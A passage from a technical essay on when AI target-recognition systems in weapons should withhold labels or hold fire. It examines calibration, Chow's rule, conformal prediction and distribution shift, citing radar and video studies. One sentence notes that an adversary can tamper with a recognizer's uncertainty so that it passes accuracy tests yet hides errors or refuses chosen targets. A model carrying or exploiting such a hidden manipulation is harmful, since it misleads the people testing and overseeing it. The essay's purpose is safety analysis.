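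In the test of non-declaration, which used only the ten known types, Turnbaugh's system got 77% of labels right when it had to label every vehicle. With a rule that withheld labels in close calls, it labelled 58% of the vehicles and was right about 91% of those. The error that matters most for a weapon is calling a friendly or neutral vehicle hostile. The number of these errors fell from 194 to 53, partly because the system gave fewer labels, but their share of all "hostile" labels also fell, from about 10% to about 5%. The system withheld a label from 61% of the T-72s but only 23% of the Smerch rocket launchers.

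Unknown vehicles were harder. In a replication that Turnbaugh reports, Friend's distance method identified about 70% of them as unknown from a single look, but it labeled only 23% or 24% of vehicles (the declaration rate), depending on the radar channel.

Both researchers then changed the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down on the vehicle. Training used data collected at an intended 6 to 8 degrees, and the new test data came from 10 degrees. These are Turnbaugh's results for a single look with the two radar channels combined:

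| | Angle as in training | 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration rate | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Hostile vehicles labelled hostile, among those labelled | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| Friendly or neutral vehicles labelled hostile, among those labelled | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Unknown vehicles identified as unknown | 66.1% | 52.8% |

A difference of a few degrees roughly tripled the rate at which the system called a friendly or neutral vehicle hostile. The declaration rate fell by less than one percentage point, though a useful measure of doubt would have made the system withhold many more labels. The exact sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain, because the overall critical-error rate in the same results rose only from 7.5% to 8.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

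Friend's system did react on one radar channel, where its declaration rate with two looks at each vehicle fell from 77% to 51%. That was a change in the right direction, but the share of unknown vehicles it caught also fell, from 39% to 27% on that channel and from 35% to 20% on the other.

*An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (Scherreik and Rigling, 2015) used infrared images of wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, leaving one or more classes out of training but including them in the test. It compared ordinary support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, with two versions designed to handle unknown classes. An ordinary support vector machine divides the whole space of measurements among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns even a very strange object to one of them. The study's design is sound for weapons because it measures separately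 how well a method tells known classes apart and how well its threshold rejects unknown ones. A single accuracy figure can hide a failure at either task, as it did for Turnbaugh's detector.

*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) addresses overlap between known classes. Two of its four authors were at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The method sets a separate softmax threshold for each class and requires that the rejected labels be correct no more often than a coin toss would explain. For example, at the loosest setting tested, a threshold that rejects 100 validation cases passes only if at most 57 of the rejected labels were correct. Among the thresholds that pass, the method chooses the one with the highest accuracy on the accepted cases.

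In one of their artificial data sets, which had four overlapping classes, this raised accuracy on the accepted cases from 71% to 83%. A plain cut-off of 0.5 had no effect on their two-class data, because the larger of two probabilities is practically never below 0.5.

The method doesn't require users to specify how bad an error is, which its designers count as an advantage, but for a weapon this is a serious drawback. The method would accept a batch of labels that are right 80% of the time, because that is far better than a coin toss. A threshold based on how bad an error is could easily require 99% for a weapon. The method suits an analyst who wants to lose as few good labels as possible.

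### Better calibration, same order

Softmax probabilities are often too high. The standard fix is calibration, which adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 90% of labels scored 0.9 are right. Calibration gives a weapon what it needs to apply Chow's rule, but it does much less to improve the trade-off between acceptance rate and error, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows.

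They start from an ideal selective classifier, which accepts every correct label before any wrong one. If a model has accuracy a when it labels everything, the ideal accuracy at acceptance rate c is

1 when c ≤ a, and a/c when c > a.

The hypothetical recognizer that mislabelled 80 of 1,000 vehicles has an a of 0.92, so an ideal ranking would let it act on 920 vehicles without an error. In fact it had made 14 errors by the time it had accepted 700. Its accuracy at that point was 98% instead of 100%, and Rabanser and Papernot call the difference, here two percentage points, the selective classification gap. They prove that five quantities together set an upper limit on it:

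gap ≤ noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + slack.

Noise is doubt that no model could remove, as when a tank and a truck look identical at long range. The next term covers error from a model too simple to learn the best rule. Ranking error arises when wrong labels score higher than right ones. Sampling error comes from the limited number of test cases, and slack covers imperfect training and distribution shift. The terms interact, since a better model often ranks its labels better too, so an engineer cannot always tell which term caused a given gap.

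Calibration mostly preserves the ranking of cases by score. Isotonic regression, a common method, changes the scores but never moves a lower score above a higher one. The 700 highest-scoring cases therefore stay the same, as do the errors among them.

Temperature scaling is the most widely used method. It divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2.0, 1.68 and −0.4 become 1.0, 0.84 and −0.2, and the top probability falls from 0.55 to 0.46. Scaling can change how images rank by top probability, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and almost nothing, and another has 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185. At T = 2 their top probabilities become about 0.50 and 0.48, so the first image now ranks higher. Such swaps depend only on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. They add no information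 about the image, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the possible gain is small.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, support this. Temperature scaling consistently improved the calibration of three kinds of network but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can move a case up or down the list.

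A recognizer can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to hold fire. If it gave every case a score of 0.92 and was right 92% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated on that data, but nobody could use its scores to tell which cases were more likely to be wrong.

### When the images change

Rabanser and Papernot also tested what happens when the new images differ from the training images. One test used photographs that software had corrupted at several levels of severity. The other involved detecting cancer in tissue scans from a hospital whose scans were not in the training data. The label rule stayed the same in both tests, so these were covariate shifts, the mild kind of shift. The gap still widened, and more so as the corruption became more severe.

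A wider gap means that the extra errors are mixed in with the correct labels, some of them above the cut-off. A recognizer that makes more errors in fog could still be safe if the extra errors all had low scores, because the weapon would then abstain more often. Rabanser and Papernot advise combining selective prediction with better ranking or with a separate check for shift.

Part of the reason may be that a network relies on cues its designers never intended. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes such a flaw in MSTAR, the standard collection of radar images of ground vehicles. The backgrounds correlate so strongly with the vehicles that recognizers can often name the right target even when it is absent from the scene. A high score on that data may therefore partly reflect the background. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic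 Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes new target types and unseen imaging conditions among the things an effective radar recognizer still has to handle.

Sometimes the images are clear but there is less to see. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first received up to 18 frames from each video, then only 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and the mean fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. A second score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, rose very slightly.

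Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has, but the results support only a narrower claim. With no cut-off, removing frames raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames evidently mattered little for most questions, and there was no reason for confidence to fall by two-thirds. With a cut-off of 0.71, the acceptance rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7% and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, so the cut-off worked as intended. In Ortiz's main example, a question about two dogs, the model was right with all the frames and wrong with six. Its confidence in the wrong answer was 0.70, just low enough for the cut-off to reject it.

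Another part of the experiment supports Ortiz's argument better. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy without a cut-off fell from 82% to 77%, but the average score based on letter probabilities fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. This is the more worrying result for a drone that loses sight of a vehicle behind trees, because what the camera missed might have changed the label.

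### The Air Force's missile test

The best-known military example comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force intelligence official. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recognizer performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile and its sensor viewed the ground at a slant. The testers then had it look for several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on this second task at "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence was 90%.

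A summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) dates the report to December of that year. Later accounts have exaggerated it slightly. Military Times says that the system scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original describes a test with a second sensor. People usually cite the case as a failure caused by a new viewing angle, although the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. Simpson did not say how many trials there were or how the system computed its confidence. The figures are an official's recollection of one test, so they are best read as an illustration.

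A cut-off can fail badly when a recognizer's scores overstate its accuracy. Suppose abstaining carries a loss of 20 and an error a loss of 100, so that Chow's rule sets the cut-off at 80%. A score of 90% passes. If that score were accurate, the expected loss from acting would be 10, half the loss from abstaining. If the true accuracy is 25%, the expected loss from acting is 75, nearly four times the loss from abstaining. A cut-off of 99% would have stopped the weapon if every score had been exactly 90%, but 90% may be an average, with many individual scores above it.

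Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted by Defense One, likewise traces such failures to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. More varied data would help, but it is hard to get because photographs of other countries' missiles are much scarcer than photographs of pedestrians. An enemy also has a strong incentive to present its vehicles in ways that no one has photographed.

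Much of the score's unreliability arises because it usually comes from the same network as the label. If a truck seen from an unfamiliar angle produces the internal pattern of a tank, that pattern makes both the label wrong and the score high. The score works better on familiar images, but the labels there are mostly right already, so abstaining prevents fewer errors. The score is therefore least reliable when a commander would most want the weapon to hold fire.

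Rabanser's thesis shows that an adversary can also manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors, or to make the model refuse cases, while its overall accuracy stays high. A recognizer altered in this way could pass an ordinary accuracy test and then make the weapon hold fire whenever a particular vehicle appeared.

The scores are still useful. Ortiz's cut-off held its error rate with a third of the frames, Turnbaugh's rule halved the share of false "hostile" labels under familiar conditions, and ensembles improve the ranking. But a weapon should not depend on such a score to detect a change in conditions when a simpler instrument can do it. A drone can use its altitude and camera tilt to determine that it is looking straight down. If testing covered only oblique views, a rule that ignores all labels from overhead would have caught the Air Force's failure whatever the recognizer's confidence.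 Such a rule works only for changes that someone listed in advance and that the drone can measure, so it would not cover the combine harvester.

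## Conformal prediction as a rule for holding fire

Conformal prediction sets its cut-off using calibration cases, so its guarantee holds even when a recognizer's probabilities are wrong. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only a few lines of code and works with any trained recognizer.

### The algorithm

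The steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). Engineers choose an error level a, say 5%, and set aside n calibration cases.

1. For each calibration case, compute a score that is high when the recognizer did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that it gave the true label.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one ranked (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. This is the threshold.
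3. For a new image, compute the score for every possible label and return each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and a = 5%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. Suppose the 950th score is 0.62. A label then enters the set if its probability is at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The drone's image has 0.55 for "tank", 0.40 for "truck" and 0.05 for everything else, so its set contains "tank" and "truck". An image with 0.97 for "tank" gets "tank" alone, and one with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 gets an empty set.

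If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, the method guarantees a set coverage of at least 1 − a, even if the recognizer is inaccurate. The score of the new case's true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% probability of landing in the first 950. Whenever it does, the set contains the true label.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, but it is still hard to meet on a battlefield. Images from a test range in summer are not exchangeable with an image from a front line in winter, and 999 frames of ten vehicles are not exchangeable with a frame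 of an eleventh vehicle. The next section covers conformal methods that adjust for changed conditions.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 1,000 cases and a at 10%, Angelopoulos and Bates find that the coverage from any one set is typically between 88% and 92%. A weapon has only one calibration set, and the guarantee doesn't show whether that set gives coverage above or below the average.

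### From a set of labels to a decision

Under the one-label firing rule, the weapon engages only if the prediction set contains exactly one label and that label is a permitted target. Otherwise it holds fire or refers the case to an operator. Some robots use the same rule to decide when to ask for help. If the recognizer distinguishes several kinds of enemy tank, engineers can merge them into one label so that uncertainty between two kinds does not stop the weapon from firing.

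Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study this rule for two classes. They interpret a set with both labels as ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. This interpretation makes sense for a distance score, which can be bad for every label at once, and it would then separate the murky tank from the combine harvester. With softmax probabilities, a set is empty when the labels nearly tie and none reaches the cut-off. The harvester that scored 0.99 for "tank" would get a set containing only "tank", and the weapon would fire.

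The 95% guarantee does not help here, because the harvester's true label is not on the list, so no set could contain it. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a separate conformal test for outliers, which ranks new objects against known ones. It guarantees that the system will wrongly flag no more than a chosen share of known objects, but not that it will catch any share of unknown ones. In their example, the system caught 70% of toxic online comments with false flags limited to 10%. This guarantee limits how often a weapon needlessly spares a known target, which is the less important error, but not how many harvesters pass as known objects.

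Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) point out in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* that with two classes, a single threshold and softmax scores, the one-label rule is Chow's rule with a cut-off taken from the calibration ranking. So the conformal step cannot correct a recognizer that ranks wrong labels above right ones.

### What 95% set coverage allows

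At an error level of 5%, about 50 of 1,000 prediction sets may lack the true label. If 900 of the sets hold one label, all 50 misses could be among them, an error rate of 5.6%. If only 500 hold one label, the rate could be 10%. Lowering the error level does not always reduce this maximum, because it adds labels to the sets and so can leave fewer with only one. If halving the level to 2.5% cut the number of one-label sets from 900 to 400, the highest possible error rate among them would rise from 5.6% to 6.25%.

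The error rate among strikes can be much higher, since most one-label sets may contain a label for something the weapon would not attack. Suppose 100 of the 900 one-label sets contain "tank" and the rest contain labels for civilian vehicles. If all 50 misses fell among those 100, half of the strikes would be false engagements, and the guarantee would still hold.

The misses can also fall on a single class. If only 20 of the 1,000 objects are buses, the recognizer can label every one of them "tank" and use less than half of its allowed misses. A rare class has little effect on the threshold because the threshold is calculated from all the calibration cases together.

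High set coverage does not guarantee safety. Suppose a recognizer with three labels produces random scores. At 95% set coverage, about 7 sets in 1,000 would contain only one label, and two-thirds of those labels would be wrong. Coverage would stay at 95% because most of the other sets would contain all three labels.

### A threshold for each class

The most direct fix is to calibrate each class separately. Engineers run the algorithm on the buses alone to get a threshold for "bus", then on the trucks alone, and so on. A new image's set includes "bus" if its score for "bus" is no higher than the bus threshold. The guarantee then holds within each class, so the set for a bus contains "bus" with probability at least 1 − a, whatever share of the traffic is buses.

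This is the version that suits a weapon. Under the one-label rule, the weapon can strike a bus only if "bus" is missing from the prediction set, so the chance of striking any given bus is at most a. That limit still holds if the mix of vehicles changes, as long as the buses look like those in the calibration data.

The error level limits the share of buses that are struck, not the share of strikes that hit buses. In Charles Trumbull's example, with an assumed 95 buses for every 5 armoured vehicles, an error level of 0.1% would allow about 0.095 strikes on buses per 100 vehicles. If the weapon still struck 99% of the armoured vehicles, 98.1% of its strikes would hit armoured vehicles, just short of the 99% that Chow's rule required.

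Low error levels need a lot of calibration data. The rank in step 2 cannot exceed n, so each class needs at least 1/a − 1 cases of its own. That is 19 cases for an error level of 5% and 999 for 0.1%. If a class has fewer, its threshold becomes infinite and its label enters every set. A weapon calibrated at 0.1% with only 500 pictures of buses would include "bus" in every set, so it would fail safely by never firing.

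Even with 999 cases, the 99.9% coverage guarantee holds only on average. The threshold is then the highest score in the class, and there is a 37% chance that true coverage is below 99.9%. To be 95% confident of reaching 99.9%, engineers need 2,995 cases, the same number that ordinary testing requires when it finds no errors.

An error level set for a whole class may not hold for groups within it. If 2% of buses are green, a recognizer can miss every green bus and still meet a 5% error level for buses. Engineers can calibrate separately for any group that the weapon can recognize when it has to decide, such as images taken at night, but each group needs its own data. Ten classes in four lighting conditions would take 39,960 calibration cases at a 0.1% error level.

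No method can protect every possible group this way without unreasonably large prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the prediction is a number, guaranteeing coverage in every group above a given size requires ranges nearly as wide as those from the crudest solution, which is to multiply the error level a by the smallest group's share of cases. If a is 5% and the smallest groups make up 1% of cases, the crude solution requires overall coverage of about 99.95%. Someone therefore has to list in advance the groups that matter.

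### Controlling the loss instead of the misses

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, limits an average loss that the designer defines. The loss must have an upper limit, B, and must never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. A simple cut-off works better here than set size. The weapon fires if the probability of a permitted target is at least λ, so raising λ can only remove strikes. Set size is a poor measure of caution because a set that grows from empty to "tank" turns holding fire into a strike.

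The loss might be 1 for striking an occupied civilian vehicle, 0.1 for an empty one and 0 for everything else. Engineers then choose the lowest λ at which the average loss on the calibration cases is no more than

a − (B − a)/n.

If new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the expected loss per object is at most a. With a maximum loss B of 1, a limit a of 0.1% and 10,000 calibration cases, the average loss permitted on those cases is 0.09%, equivalent to nine strikes on occupied vehicles. With 999 calibration cases, no such strikes are permitted.

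This lets a designer treat a bus full of children differently from a parked lorry, but it brings back the argument over how much weight to give each error. The loss is also averaged over all objects the weapon meets, not just those it strikes. If one object in 1,000 is a tank, an expected loss of 0.1% allows about as many strikes on occupied civilian vehicles as there are tanks. The method cannot directly control the share of strikes that are wrong, because that share can rise as λ rises. For losses like that, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend Learn then Test, which tests candidate cut-offs and corrects for the number tried, much like the certification described earlier.

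Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues go straight to the error rate among accepted cases. With two classes, a set with both labels cannot miss and an empty set always does, so all other misses are in one-label sets:

error rate among one-label sets = (a − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

If 1,000 objects at a 5% error level produce 20 empty sets and 900 one-label sets, the estimated error rate among the one-label sets is (50 − 20)/900, or 3.3%. Engineers can calculate this without knowing what any of the objects were, which would be useful after a trial flight over countryside where nothing has been labelled. But the formula assumes that the 5% error rate holds. If the countryside differs from the calibration data, the estimate will be wrong, and engineers may not be able to tell from the counts.

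The formula is exact only for a version of the method that learns each true label before the next prediction. For a fixed calibration set, the authors run the method at a stricter level,

a − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 cases and δ at 5%, a promise of 5% requires running at 1.1%. Their printed bound for one-label sets then uses the 1.1% in place of a, although their argument supports only the original 5%. With 900 one-label sets in 1,000 and no empty ones, that is the difference between 1.3% and 5.6%, and a tester should use the larger figure.

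For individual classes, the formula gives only a conservative upper limit, because nobody can count how many of the empty sets belonged to buses. The method can also abstain very often. On a small chemistry data set, no error level produced single-label sets more than about 40% of the time.

### Two tests outside the military

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) added a second threshold for abstaining to a conformal method meant for self-driving vehicles. They aimed for 90% set coverage and tested the method on two collections of photographs and a collection of three-dimensional shapes, which stood in for laser-scanner data. They used software to add rain, fog, snow or motion blur at five levels of severity.

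The headline result, that abstention rose from 13.5% to 63.4% as conditions got worse, combines figures from different data. The first is for three-dimensional shapes under mild disturbance, and the second is for ImageNet photographs in simulated rain, where the system abstained about half the time even in mild conditions. The change within a single data set is more informative. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, heavier motion blur raised abstention from 27% to 58% and lowered set coverage from 92.3% to 77.2%, so the share of sets without the true label roughly tripled.

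The average set size on CIFAR-100 ranged from 1.9 labels in the mildest conditions to 6.8 in the worst, so a weapon using a one-label rule would probably have held fire more often in heavy blur. It is unclear whether it would have held fire in the right cases, because the study's five measures do not include the error rate among one-label sets. The abstention rule is also ambiguous, because it compares a label's score with the second threshold without specifying which label. If it uses the true label, as the calibration step does, the abstention figures describe a system that already has access to the correct answer.

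Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova made a more useful comparison, using software that checks passport photographs. For each of 14 requirements, such as open eyes or no sunglasses, the system could accept the photograph, reject it or ask for a retake. The images were synthetic, and no person appeared in both the calibration and the test data.

At a 10% error level, a single threshold gave about 90% coverage overall. Average coverage was 81% among photographs that broke a requirement, and 37% among those that broke the requirement on unnatural bands of colour, so the bus problem also occurs in practice. Separate calibration brought the average for every requirement to between 89% and 92%.

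The study also compared the conformal rules with ordinary abstention rules tuned on the same calibration data. The error in the study most like a weapon's false engagement is passing a photograph that breaks a requirement.

| Rule | Sent to retake | Violations passed as compliant | Compliant cases flagged as violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 9.6% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 7.3% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
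| Conformal, one threshold | 7.4% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Conformal, one per class | 10.4% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Conformal, adaptive sets | 7.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Chow's rule let through as few violations as the conformal rule with separate calibration, with fewer false alarms and slightly fewer retakes. The adaptive rule, which adds labels from the most likely down until their probabilities reach a calibrated total, did slightly better than Chow's rule on all three measures, but its guarantee does not cover each class separately. A designer who cares only about measured performance has little reason in these results to prefer separate calibration. However, separate calibration adds a limit that someone can set before the test and an auditor can check afterwards. This has some value to whoever must approve a weapon, but only where the exchangeability assumption is credible.

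With 14 checks on one photograph, the chance that all 14 sets contained the right label was only 27%. Raising the coverage of each check to 99.3% brought that chance to 91%, but between 96% and 100% of photographs then needed a retake. At that level, calibrating each requirement separately needed at least 139 examples of its violation. Even the requirement with the most examples usually had fewer, so the thresholds were almost always infinite. A weapon that checks for a tank, a red cross and people nearby may not need the higher coverage. If it fires only when every check passes, it can strike a vehicle with a red cross only if the red-cross check misses, and the limit on how often that check misses still applies.

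The passport study lacks evidence where a weapon's designer would most want it. Every image within its scope broke exactly one requirement, so the classifiers could use the other checks as clues. No image met every requirement, so the study could not test the decision to accept a whole photograph, which corresponds to a weapon's decision to fire.

### Military target data

There appears to be no public test of the one-label firing rule on military target data. The closest work is *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024), which used radar images of known and unknown targets, with little measured data for training and calibration. It produced sets that include the true target, with an error rate the user chooses. The abstract gives no set sizes or rate of false engagements. A civilian counterpart is *Aerial Image Classification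 in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025), which studies conformal sets on aerial images of varied events, also with few labelled examples.

Scarce data is likely to be the main obstacle to using conformal prediction in weapons. If each target type is calibrated separately with 100 measured images, the lowest error level at which the weapon can still fire is about 1%. Simulated images could enlarge the calibration set, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated vehicles rather than real ones.

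## What can be guaranteed when conditions change

A conformal guarantee holds for images like those in the calibration data, but a weapon will also encounter images unlike them. Several theorems cover this case, but each requires some knowledge of the field, meaning the place and time in which the weapon operates. That knowledge might be a measure of how far the field differs from the test range, the true labels of past cases, or just a large collection of unlabelled images.

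### How far set coverage can fall

If nobody corrects for the change, set coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the field data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the bound as easy to show:

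set coverage in the field ≥ set coverage on calibration-like data − total variation distance.

Suppose a recognizer has a 99% guarantee and all its calibration images show vehicles at a slant. In the field, 30% of images come from directly overhead and the rest are slanted views of the usual kind. Overhead views have probability 0 in the calibration data and 0.3 in the field, so the distance is 0.3 and the guarantee drops to 69%. Actual coverage can be almost as low as that. If the prediction set misses the true label in every overhead image, coverage is 0.7 × 99% = 69.3%.

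Coverage can also fall much less at the same distance. If overhead views made up 10% of the calibration images and 40% of the field images, the distance would again be 0.3. Overhead views would be only four times as common in the field as in calibration, so the 1% miss rate could at most quadruple, and coverage could not fall below 96%. Even a modest share of overhead views in the calibration data therefore limits the loss of coverage when they become more common. If the calibration data has none, adding more slanted views does not help.

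The distance between the distributions is unknown in the field. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out that estimating it is impractical without the density of each distribution, a function that gives the relative likelihood of every possible image. The paper proposes two other ways to quantify the loss of coverage, using unlabelled data.

Other researchers compare scores instead of images. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that is unaffected by any change, such as snow on a roof, that leaves the scores the same. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older bound allows coverage to fall by 200 percentage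 points, and so guarantees nothing, while the new one still supports 90% coverage. For a recognizer, though, the conformal score depends on the true label, so measuring either distance between scores directly requires labelled images from the field, and engineers who had enough of those could recalibrate instead.

Engineers who have only a few labelled cases from the field can give them more weight, using a method from Barber and colleagues in which each calibration case has a weight fixed in advance. If the cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of 2d − d², where d is the distance between the source of each case and the field. Suppose there are 50 labelled images from the theatre, with d = 0.05, and 1,000 from a test range, with d = 0.3. The 50 theatre images alone are too few for a 99% guarantee, which needs at least 99 cases. If all the images are used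 with equal weights, the bound on the loss is 49 percentage points. If each test-range image gets a twentieth of the weight of a theatre image, the bound falls to 30 points. On Australian electricity data, this kind of weighting kept coverage near its 90% target during a long period when the ordinary method fell far below it, but there recent labelled data kept arriving.

### Reweighting for a known change

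Under covariate shift, it is possible to restore the full guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this with the ratio

w(x) = density of image x in the field / density of image x in the calibration data.

Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration score equally. The weighted version gives calibration case i the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

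where x is the new image. The new image's own weight, w(x) divided by the same total, counts as an infinitely bad score. The threshold is the score at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 1 − a, where a is the error level.

Suppose engineers calibrate on 900 daytime and 100 night-time images, but half the images in the field are taken at night. The weight w is then 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night images, so each night image counts nine times as much as a day image. This uneven weighting reduces precision. A common formula for the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), gives 360, so the 1,000 weighted images provide about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

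A new night image has a weight of 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, which leaves about 99.5% for the calibration scores. An error level of 0.1% requires 99.9%, so the threshold is infinite and a weapon using the one-label rule would hold fire. If the ratios are right, the method therefore automatically abstains on images that are much more common in the field than in the calibration data.

The theorem has two other conditions. An image must have the same label in the field as in the calibration data, which fails for pickups that look the same but belong to farmers in one district and a militia in the next. Every kind of image in the field must also have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, which fails for the combine harvester because it had no chance of appearing there.

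Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratio raised the average under the shift to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split.

They knew the ratio exactly because they had created the shift themselves, in two of five inputs. For a camera image, which has hundreds of thousands of inputs, engineers can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration images from unlabelled field images, but errors in the estimate cause errors in the coverage. Barber and colleagues note that this method can lose its guarantee even when no shift has occurred, while their own method keeps its guarantee in that case because its weights are fixed in advance.

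It would be more realistic to weight by a few conditions that the drone already records, such as time of day, altitude and camera angle. The guarantee would then hold only if field images resembled calibration images taken under the same conditions, and an enemy can prevent that with new camouflage.

Density ratios can also serve as the abstention score itself. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) build such scores from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to test one hypothesis against another. They tested the scores on image and language tasks under covariate shift, which they call relatively underexplored in selective classification, and the scores consistently beat existing ones. This is evidence that the scores are better at ranking inputs by how likely the model is to be wrong, but it does not limit the error rate in a new theatre.

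### Adjusting after every case

Adaptive conformal inference requires no assumption about how conditions change. The method, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, updates the error level after every case:

new level = old level + step × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set lacked the true label and 0 if it contained it. With a target of 5%, a starting level of 5% and a step of 0.05, one miss cuts the level from 5% to 0.25%, so the next sets are larger. A second miss in a row takes it to −4.5%. At a negative level, the set contains every label, so it cannot miss. Each success then adds only 0.25 percentage points, and a weapon using the one-label rule would hold fire for the next 18 cases.

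After T cases, in any order and from any source, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + step) / (T × step),

where a₁ is the starting level. With the numbers above, this is (0.95 + 0.05)/(0.05 × T), or 20/T. Over 20 engagements the limit is 100 percentage points, so the guarantee is empty. Over 2,000 it is one point.

The step in this example is already large. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the level fairly stable. With that step and their target of 10%, the bound is 181/T, or nine percentage points after 2,000 cases. Raising the step to 0.5 in the weapon example would tighten the bound to 2.9/T, but a single miss would make the next 17 sets contain every label. Those sets cannot miss, so the average would recover without the recognizer getting any better at telling a tank from a truck.

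Like ordinary set coverage, the average includes cases where the weapon holds fire, so it does not limit the error rate among strikes. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this kind of average as a weaker guarantee for when the shift is arbitrary and unknown.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock-price volatility. For the four stocks they highlight, a fixed error level led to long departures from the 90% target, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to the target. The method adjusts using the true answer, which the market supplies every day but which a drone that flies past a vehicle may never get. If the drone strikes, the true label may arrive late or not at all, and the system can adjust to a false engagement only after the harm has occurred.

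Analysts could instead label several thousand reconnaissance images from unarmed flights over the theatre, and an armed drone could start with the resulting level. But the average would describe those images, and would apply to later strikes only if conditions stayed the same.

### Abstaining where the training data leaves a choice

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the distribution met in use. The method handles arbitrary test images, including ones chosen by an adversary who knows everything about the classifier. The system learns a classifier and a rule for when to use it. With high probability, it mislabels only a small share of the images it meets in use and abstains on only a small share of images like those in its training data.

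Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes labelled training images and unlabelled field images:

1. Train a classifier, h, on the labelled images.
2. Among all classifiers of the same type, find a rival that agrees with h on the training images and disagrees with it on as many field images as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a chosen share e of the field images, abstain wherever they disagree, and repeat step 2 on what remains.
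4. Otherwise, stop.

A recognizer might measure only the temperature of a vehicle's hottest point and label the vehicle a tank if it is above some cut-off. In training, every civilian vehicle was below 50°C and every tank above 70°C, so any cut-off in between fits the data. If h uses 60°C, a rival with a cut-off of 70°C labels vehicles between 60°C and 70°C differently, and a rival with a cut-off of 50°C labels those between 50°C and 60°C differently. If the field images include enough vehicles in these ranges, the system abstains on them, however high h's confidence scores are.

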